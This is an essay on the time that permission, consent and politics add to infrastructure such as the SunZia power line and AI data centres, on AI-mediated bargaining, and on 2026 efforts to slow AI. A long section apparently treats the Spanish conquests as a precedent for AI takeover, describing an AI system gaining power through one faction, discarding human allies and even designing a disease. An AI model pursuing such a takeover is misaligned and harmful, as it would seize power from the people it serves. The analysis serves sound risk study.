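SunZia is a wind farm in New Mexico with a 550-mile line that carries its electricity to Arizona. About two thirds of the electricity then goes on to California. The project can supply about a million homes. The developer SouthWestern Power Group first planned the line in 2006, according to CleanTechnica's *Massive Texas Sized Wind Energy Transmission Project To Finally Link NM AZ* (2023). Its current owner, Pattern Energy, announced in June 2026 that the $11 billion project was fully operational, according to Reuters' *Biggest ever U.S. clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades*.

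Land in the American West is divided among federal, state, local and private owners, so a long power line needs several agencies and dozens of landowners to agree, as & the West explains in *Transmission Transmission Transmission*. Most of the dates below come from *U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich’s Work to Deliver on the Promise*, published by his office. Heinrich campaigned for the project, so this account is more reliable on dates than on which parties were unreasonable.

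| Interval | Length | Where the time mostly went |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009: first plan to start of federal review | About 3 years | Working time |
| 2009–January 2015: first federal approval | About 6 years | Permission time |
| January 2015–May 2023: state approvals, new route, second federal approval | Just over 8 years | Permission time, with some redesign |
| May–September 2023: preparations for building | 4 months | Working time |
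| September 2023–June 2026: construction and testing | 2 years 9 months | Physical time |

The military caused one of the longest disputes, a two-year disagreement over less than 1% of the route. In May 2011 the Defense Department accepted the route preferred by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), a federal land agency, provided that part of it moved north. But White Sands Missile Range, a nearby test site, kept asking for other routes, and a year later the department sided with the range. In September 2013 Heinrich asked the department to have a research laboratory study the problem. The laboratory finished within six months, and the two agencies soon agreed that the company would bury five miles of the line.

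New Mexico's utility regulator then dismissed the company's application for not specifying the line's route precisely enough. (Heinrich's office dates this to 2017, but the newspaper report it links to is from September 2018.) After talks with conservation groups and the military, the company proposed a different route in December 2020. That route needed a second federal approval, which came in May 2023.

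If AI systems had planned and built SunZia instantly, getting permission would still have taken about 14 years. Removing only the permission time would have cut the total from 20 years to about six. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because the company was also looking for money and customers during those years, and the dates don't show how long that would have taken alone.

### Four months for a data centre

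Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. Musk announced at the start of September 2024 that it was running, so work would have begun in early May, about a month before the people of Memphis, Tennessee, heard of the project. The company used an empty appliance factory, so it didn't need to find open land or put up the main building.

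The local grid could at first supply only about 8 megawatts (MW), a small fraction of what the chips needed, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that supplies the region's electricity, approved 150 MW in November 2024, two months after the computer started running. The substation that delivered this power was ready in May 2025. Waiting for it would have delayed full operation by about eight months.

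The turbines stood close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had a lot of industrial pollution. The county health department treated them as temporary equipment that needed no air permit in its first year. The Southern Environmental Law Center disagreed. It counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in spring 2025, and in June it gave notice that it intended to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July, about ten months after Colossus began operating, and opponents appealed.

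Little of this speed required unusual intelligence. xAI had the money for the turbines, local officials were welcoming, and the company relied on a generous reading of the rules. It also started before it had all the permissions, so getting them took longer than 122 days. Meanwhile, the neighbours breathed exhaust from turbines whose legality was in dispute.

A data centre can go wherever there is a suitable building and a county willing to approve it, but SunZia, a power line from New Mexico to Arizona, had to cross the land between them. If AI systems can choose where to build, they may spend less time getting permission than SunZia's history suggests.

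### Texas changes its mind

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. None could go ahead until the audit was complete. Less than a year earlier, Abbott had called Texas the epicentre of American AI. ERCOT had connection requests for about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand it had ever recorded, and data centres accounted for about 90% of them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Developers had to disclose their tax breaks, owners, power and water use, and plans for limiting noise.

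Many of these data centres will never be built. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, quotes the chair of Texas's utility commission: "a lot of that load will not actually come here". If a developer wants one site but applies in five places to improve its chances, the grid operator sees five times the real demand. AI systems that can fill in applications at almost no cost might make such queues even longer. A 2025 Texas law discourages speculative requests by requiring applicants to prove that they control a site and to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

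The August order left large gaps. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of at least 75 MW, as KERA News reports in *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The order also didn't cover parts of the state outside ERCOT's grid, or data centres that built their own power plants. A company that could afford its own gas turbines could therefore go ahead, much as xAI had in Memphis.

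The exemption for self-powered sites lasted seven weeks. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental commission to stop issuing permits for data centres and anything related to them. The order applied to self-powered sites too, because a gas plant needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid. In *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (The National Law Review, 2026), lawyers expected the order to surprise companies that had chosen to generate their own power partly to avoid delay.

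Some permits got through despite the order. Two watchdog groups identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after it (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The commission said it then suspended the permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications that its staff would review (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). An AI system that could complete the form in a second would still have had to submit it on paper and wait for staff to review it.

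On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed stricter laws. Less than two weeks later the commission resumed issuing permits, although nobody had published the audit's findings. The first permit seems to have gone to a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX is planning at its base in Starbase. SpaceX had taken over xAI earlier in the year. On 3 December ERCOT was still finishing the audit and planned to present it two weeks later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Hinojosa takes office on 19 January.

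A developer who began a two-year project in July 2026 could not have known which of these rules would apply. Better forecasting might have helped a little, but the election surprised most observers.

### Whether the delay is waste

The strongest argument that SunZia's delay was wasteful is that different authorities kept reopening the same question. The Defense Department accepted a route and then rejected it, and the state turned down an application for a line that the BLM had already approved. Meanwhile the West went without a wind farm that could supply a million homes, and other power stations, many of them gas-fired, had to generate the electricity instead. Landowners and the people running a missile range had strong reasons to object to the line, but the harm from the delay was spread over so many people that hardly anyone had reason to campaign about it.

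Heinrich thinks such a project should reach final approval in five or six years instead of 17, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Σε λειτουργία το μεγαλύτερο έργο καθαρής ενέργειας στις ΗΠΑ*. On that schedule, SunZia would have taken eight or nine years including construction, less than half the time it actually took. People could make that reform without AI.

But some of the delay improved the project. The bird conservation group Audubon Southwest first opposed the line and later supported it, as Electrical Contractor reports in *Breaking Transmission Line News SunZia Nears the Finish Line*. In between, the developers studied the local sandhill cranes, moved the line alongside existing ones and agreed to light it so that birds could see it. They used part of the delay to learn things that nobody knew at the start, as researchers did during the 89 days of the RECOVERY trial.

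The Texas pause also produced information about data centres. When the utility commission had earlier asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. In the audit, with their connections at stake, 95% of projects responded. The questions were different, but the threat probably made a difference. Even so, by 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to make their answers public.

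The dispute over the power line through Arizona's San Pedro Valley is harder to describe as either waste or research. The Tohono O'odham Nation, the San Carlos Apache Tribe and two conservation groups sued the federal government in 2024, saying the line would irreversibly damage sacred places, some of which contained human remains. The Bureau of Land Management said the route avoided direct harm to the sites its surveys had found. A judge refused to stop construction because the government had settled the route in 2015, which made the claim too late, Native News Online reports.

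In May 2025 an appeals court ruled that the claim had been filed in time, according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal* (2025). It also found the tribes' allegation that they had not been properly consulted plausible, but didn't decide whether it was true. By then the company had finished building in the valley, its spokesman told The Copper Courier (2025). A faster builder would have finished even earlier, so the ruling would have mattered less.

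The Tohono O'odham chairman said his nation supports clean energy "when it is done the right way", in a statement on Chairman Terry Rambler's *Ruling Acknowledges Cultural Importance of San Pedro Valley Region*. No route through the valley would satisfy someone who opposes any power line there, though a more intelligent planner might have found a route that damaged fewer sites.

Data centres can also create real conflicts over money. In Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's Stargate project has a large data centre campus, rents have risen by nearly 50%, and the city's sales tax revenue was recently 34% higher than a year earlier. The campus may not have caused all of either increase. But a landlord and a tenant could both understand these figures and still want different things from the next data centre.

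I think at least the two years spent on five miles of cable were mostly wasted, since six months of study was enough to find a solution. But the same isn't true of all 14 years. Part of that time went into getting people's consent instead of overruling them, and an AI system that respected their right to refuse would need some of it too.

### Bargaining with thousands of people

AI might reduce the cost of negotiating with everyone affected by a new power line or data centre. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes that AI delegates negotiate on people's behalf. The name comes from Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who has which rights, neighbours will find the arrangement with the greatest total benefit. In practice they often don't, because bargaining with everyone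 costs too much.

Suppose a data centre's turbines disturb 2,000 households, each of which would pay up to $500 a year for quiet. Silencers would cost $600,000 a year and provide quiet worth $1 million, so they are worth installing. If the law permits the noise, the households could pay for the silencers at $300 each and still be better off. But if meetings and lawyers cost $400 per household, arranging the deal would cost $800,000, twice what it would gain. If delegates could arrange it for $5 per household, the deal would be well worth making.

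If the law instead gave the households a right to quiet, the company would install the silencers and pay the $600,000 a year itself. The neighbourhood would be equally quiet either way, but who pays depends on who holds the right, and easier bargaining doesn't settle who should hold it. Krier leaves that to law and government, which would also enforce the deals. People would still argue and vote about it, and those with the most to lose might argue longer.

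Private information is another obstacle. Suppose a power line must cross the land of 100 owners, and each would lose between nothing and $10,000, with every amount equally likely and known only to the owner. The company has $750,000 to spend on compensation and the average total loss is $500,000, so the line is almost certainly worth building. If the company offers everyone $7,500, each owner has a 75% chance of accepting, but the chance that all 100 accept is less than one in a trillion. To be sure that everyone accepts, it would have to offer $10,000 each, or $1 million in total, which it can't afford.

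Asking the owners what they would lose doesn't help if a higher answer brings a higher payment. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that if everyone has a veto and private information, and no outsider pays the difference, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the number of people grows, whatever procedure they use. Faster delegates would face the same problem. They would need a trustworthy way to verify each owner's loss, perhaps by examining private records without revealing them to the company.

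When a few owners refuse to sell, governments usually force them to, at a price that a court considers fair. Developers also already pay for goodwill. NS Energy's *Pattern Energy launches SunZia energy project in US* reports that Pattern expects SunZia to pay $1.3 billion over 30 years to schools, local authorities and landowners. AI could help divide such money more precisely, but it would be less useful when someone thinks that no payment makes it right to disturb a grave.

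The best-known experiment in this area tested whether people could agree on a written statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to choose a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it.

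Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The advantage was modest, but the language model was already old in 2024, and a newer one might do much better. However, nobody in the experiment stood to lose a house or the view from it, and a statement that everyone can endorse may also avoid the question of who pays.

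Later tests have let AI systems make deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of Claude bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 of the company's employees and completed 186 deals. Employees represented by a stronger model got better prices, and those represented by a weaker one generally didn't notice they were at a disadvantage. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft Research put AI buyers and sellers in a simulated market and found that buyers tended to accept the first reasonable offer without comparing it with others.

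AI delegates can evidently complete simple sales already, and better models may compare offers more carefully. Unequal bargaining strength could be harder to remove. A data centre company would probably have the best model available, while a neighbouring household might use a free one and never learn what it had given up. A government could provide equally good delegates for everyone, but residents would then have to trust its choice of model. In Texas, they might distrust that choice because the government also wanted the data centres.

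### Special economic zones

A government in a hurry may exempt projects from the usual permission process. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the United States and China both have extremely capable AI systems, and each fears that the other will turn its systems into industrial and military power first. Both create special economic zones, areas where many of the usual rules don't apply, so that AI systems can direct the building of factories and robots without the usual delays. By creating such a zone, a government approves thousands of projects at once, in advance. Each project then spends almost no time waiting for permission, though construction still takes time.

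The two governments face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which relaxing the rules amounts to defecting. It seems true that rivalry can make governments accept risks they would otherwise refuse, as it does in the scenario, just as the pandemic made them pay for vaccines that might fail.

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that it would happen smoothly. American leaders were already speaking of a race with China, and Texas was competing with other states for data centres. Abbott still paused them in an election year, after both Democrats and Republicans had fought local projects. New York had begun a year-long halt in July, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. These governments faced less pressure than they would in the scenario, where a rival seems close to overwhelming military superiority.

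Starbase already resembles a zone in one respect. It became a city in 2025 after a vote in which most voters worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did, so the company can expect a friendly local government. But the company still needed an air permit from the state. FOX 7 Austin reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that activists in the surrounding county say the data centre will use up their water and raise their energy bills. Neighbours of a larger zone would have similar complaints, and in a democracy they could vote for somebody who promised to close it.

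## The Spanish conquests: a small united group among divided opponents

The SunZia power line took so long partly because many parties could hold up the whole project. An outsider that doesn't ask for consent can gain from the same kind of disagreement, because it needs help from only some of the people it meets. Suppose 20 cities each have a 10% chance of accepting an outsider's offer, independently of one another. The chance that at least one accepts is 88%. One ally may be enough to get an invasion started, whereas a power line would need all 20 cities to agree.

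In Mexico and Peru, a few hundred Spaniards used quarrels among their opponents to overthrow two empires. Some writers on AI see this as a precedent.

### Kokotajlo's argument

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo for AI Impacts, disputes the view that nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. By his account, Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and ruled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

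Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more practice. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for generations.

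He concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large territory quickly with a tiny share of the world's resources, a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, and little knowledge of the place. It can even do so while its members fight one another. An AI system might therefore not need miraculous weapons. It could start by advising one human faction, help that faction win, and end up as the real ruler.

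Kokotajlo says that three historical cases prove nothing about AI, and claims only that a takeover is less implausible than many people think. He denies having picked unusual successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. But smaller expeditions often failed, so takeovers by small groups seem to have succeeded only occasionally. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them reached Mexico alive. Albuquerque also failed to take Aden in 1513, which left a gap in Portugal's control of the sea routes.

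### How long the conquests took

| Step | Mexico | Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Invaders seize the ruler | November 1519 | November 1532 |
| Invaders take the capital for good | August 1521 | November 1533 |
| Main revolt against them | May–June 1520 | 1536–1537 |
| Later resistance | War in western Mexico, 1540–1542 | Inca state at Vilcabamba, until 1572 |

Cortés took about 28 months from his landing on the Gulf coast to the surrender of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Pizarro took a year from the ambush in which he seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa to his arrival in Cuzco. These time spans are based on the dates historians usually give. The Aztec emperor Moctezuma's capture is usually dated to November 1519, though some historians doubt he was really a captive that early.

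Saying that Pizarro's conquest took a year leaves out a lot of preparation. He made his first voyage towards Peru in 1524 and later returned to Spain to seek a royal licence, which he received in 1529. Cortés spent less time seeking permission because he sailed from Cuba against its governor's wishes, but the governor then sent an army after him.

### Disease and civil war

Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on the essay that European diseases, above all smallpox, explain the conquests much better than cunning does. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

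The dates partly support both. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and taken control of its ruler, so it doesn't explain how 500 men got that far, though it may well explain how they came back after the Aztecs had driven them out. The epidemic killed Moctezuma's successor within months and weakened the city's defenders. It also killed rulers among Cortés's allies, and he helped choose some of their replacements.

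In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro met Atahualpa. Two of the emperor's sons then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won. Disease and disunity are hard to separate as explanations for the conquest, because the epidemic seems to have caused the dispute over the throne.

Barnett quoted an estimate that disease killed 90–95% of the native population of the Americas. Most of those deaths came after the two capitals had fallen, so they do more to explain why Spanish rule lasted than why it began so fast. He makes a stronger argument by comparing the Americas with Africa, where diseases harmed the invaders more than the inhabitants and Europeans conquered most of the continent only in the late nineteenth century.

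Kokotajlo's best reply is the case of Albuquerque, who won without an epidemic or a civil war among his opponents. But Albuquerque wanted to hold ports, a much smaller goal than ruling an empire. The two cases that most resemble a takeover, Cortés and Pizarro, both involved a catastrophe the invaders had not planned.

### Allies with their own aims

According to the AI Impacts essay, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards would have made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the army. Nobody kept reliable counts, and the invaders' own accounts need to be read with care. In *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper, Gardiner notes that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and treated the native population as childlike. Even with only 20,000 allies, though, Spaniards would have been less than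 5% of the force.

The Spaniards' most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had surrounded and fought for decades. The Tlaxcalans first attacked the Spaniards, then joined them to end the Aztec threat. Many other cities wanted to stop paying tribute to the Aztecs. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) calls it a myth that a handful of Spaniards conquered the Aztecs alone. Other historians, such as Camilla Townsend, give more weight to European technology.

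Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other and won. Tlaxcala's leaders arguably did something similar by using the Spaniards to destroy their main enemy. They misjudged what would follow, although Tlaxcala kept its own government and some privileges under Spanish rule.

The allies also limited what Cortés could do and how fast he could do it. When his surviving men retreated to Tlaxcala in July 1520, its leaders debated whether to help them or kill them, according to Spanish accounts. A year later, after the Aztecs won a battle during the siege, most of the allied troops went home, and the attack stalled until they returned.

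In Peru, Pizarro gained support from peoples the Incas had conquered and from those who had backed Atahualpa's brother. They too had their own reasons for supporting him, and these could change. Manco Inca, for example, first ruled as Pizarro's puppet and then led the revolt of 1536.

An AI system that relied on human helpers would be in a similar position at first, since the helpers could withdraw once its plans no longer suited them. The danger for the helpers would come later, as it did for the Spaniards' allies. The Spaniards broke their treaties once they needed less help, and by then the allies had destroyed the one power that might have protected them.

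### Quarrels among the invaders

Cortés's quarrel with the governor of Cuba nearly ruined his expedition. In spring 1520 the governor sent Narváez to arrest him, with about twice as many men as Cortés had. Cortés left part of his force in Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited most of the defeated soldiers. While he was away, his deputy massacred people at a religious festival and the city rose against the Spaniards. They fled at the end of June and needed more than 13 months to retake it. Some of that time might have been necessary anyway, but the quarrel clearly set the Spaniards back.

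Pizarro's men fought each other for much longer. His partner Diego de Almagro claimed Cuzco, but Pizarro's brothers defeated him in battle in 1538 and had him executed. Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. When the Spanish Crown tried to limit the settlers' power over native workers, Pizarro's brother Gonzalo led a rebellion that lasted until 1548, and his forces killed the king's viceroy. The king had a severe principal-agent problem, because his representatives were an ocean away and had become rich enough to ignore him.

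The Spaniards were not very united. Kokotajlo suggests that they were presumably united in the ways that mattered, but this is hard to test because one can say it of any group that wins. In Peru, the order of events better explains how they won despite their divisions. The worst fighting among the Spaniards began after they had taken Cuzco, and none of the factions meant to give the country back.

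Kokotajlo infers from the Spanish conquests that AI systems could conquer the world while competing fiercely with each other. The conquests show that rivals can defeat a larger opponent. They also suggest that rivals would win sooner if they could make binding agreements, as some people expect AI systems to be able to do.

### Taking the centre and changing society

An invader who seizes a working empire can use its existing institutions. Pizarro could take control quickly partly because he left so much unchanged. The Incas had roads, storehouses and compulsory labour, and people were used to obeying orders from Cuzco. In both Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards relied on local lords to collect tribute, often for decades.

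Reorganising society took far longer than conquering it. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo forced more than a million people in the Andes to move into newly planned towns in the 1570s, about 40 years after the Spaniards captured Atahualpa. The last Inca state, in the forests around Vilcabamba, fell in 1572. In Mexico the Spaniards spent most of the sixteenth century replacing the religion, changing who owned the land and resettling villages. They had overwhelming power for much of that time and didn't ask for consent, but people could still hide, flee, rebel or keep their old customs.

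Peoples without a single ruler often held out longest. The last independent Maya kingdom fell in 1697, and the Mapuche in southern Chile kept much of their territory until the nineteenth century. Division helped the invaders find allies, but it also meant no captured ruler could order everyone to stop fighting. Similarly, an AI system that gained control of one government might take over its tax offices and police but have no authority over the rest of the world.

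### Where the comparison with AI fails

Several differences would make a takeover harder for an AI system than for the Spaniards. The Incas had probably heard nothing of Mexico's fall when Pizarro arrived, whereas people have discussed AI takeover for decades and can learn about a serious incident within hours. The Spaniards brought steel, guns and horses that their opponents lacked, but people defending themselves against an AI system would have AI systems too. AI systems also depend on people for chips and electricity, at least for now.

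Other differences would make a takeover easier for an AI system than it was for Cortés. It can already use the languages people speak, whereas he depended on interpreters, above all an enslaved woman named Malintzin. It could also run copies in many places at once, and could have much more information about human politics than he had about Mexico. It wouldn't have to force its way in, because people are already giving AI systems access to their companies and governments. No existing disease would help it as smallpox helped the Spanish, but a capable system might be able to design one that would kill people without harming machines.

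It is also uncertain whether the defenders could unite. If one AI company were ahead and its rivals formed a coalition to catch up, they would have to keep their discoveries from the leader, which is harder in a large coalition because more people might leak or sell them. Weaker countries seldom unite against the strongest one, even though they could often defeat it together.

Trade could help the coalition, however. Suppose the leader makes ten important discoveries a year and keeps them secret, while each of nine rivals makes five and licenses them to the others. Every rival can use 45 discoveries a year. The leader can use only its own ten unless it buys or steals the rest, and it earns nothing from licensing. Rich investors might cover the lost income for a few years, so the leader's best chance would be to win before the money ran out.

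### Attempts to agree on a slower pace in 2026

In 2026, companies and governments tried to agree on how to respond to AI systems that were improving very quickly, although they did not face an invading AI. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter called on the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune (2026) describes its wording as careful and slightly vague. As thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories did not request an immediate slowdown.

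The companies could agree on the problem more easily than on who should act first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company felt able to slow down alone. A company that did could lose customers and staff to its rivals without slowing the industry much.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps he proposed. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce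 the risks, but he warned that some agreements between companies would need government support to be legal.

Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. The two governments whose support mattered most were unenthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

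Later in September the United States and China nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It is unclear whether a formal session took place by then. Trump and Xi Jinping met again on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But at the summit where they met, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

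The White House accord of 29 September came 63 days after the employees' letter. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the document is not legally enforceable, and that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also does not limit how fast companies may improve their models.

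By 1 December, 126 days after the letter, Congress had not passed a law setting such a limit. Public opinion was not the main obstacle, since 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to polling cited in Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. But a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November. Even if they all voted together, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

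The government acted faster when it already had the legal power. Fortune reports that earlier in the year, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials' concerns delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. Lau and colleagues describe a rule the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. The rule was binding, but it was meant to hold back a rival and did not commit American companies to slowing down.

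The closest thing to a brake on AI in Congress was the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful systems to be slowed or shut down. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules, so if the bill became law on 3 January, when the current Congress ends, the rules would be due in early April, more than eight months after the bill was introduced. Four months is a short time for any legislature to consider a bill, so the wait in committee doesn't show that people can't agree on binding limits. An obvious attack by an AI system might also unite them much faster than a warning does.
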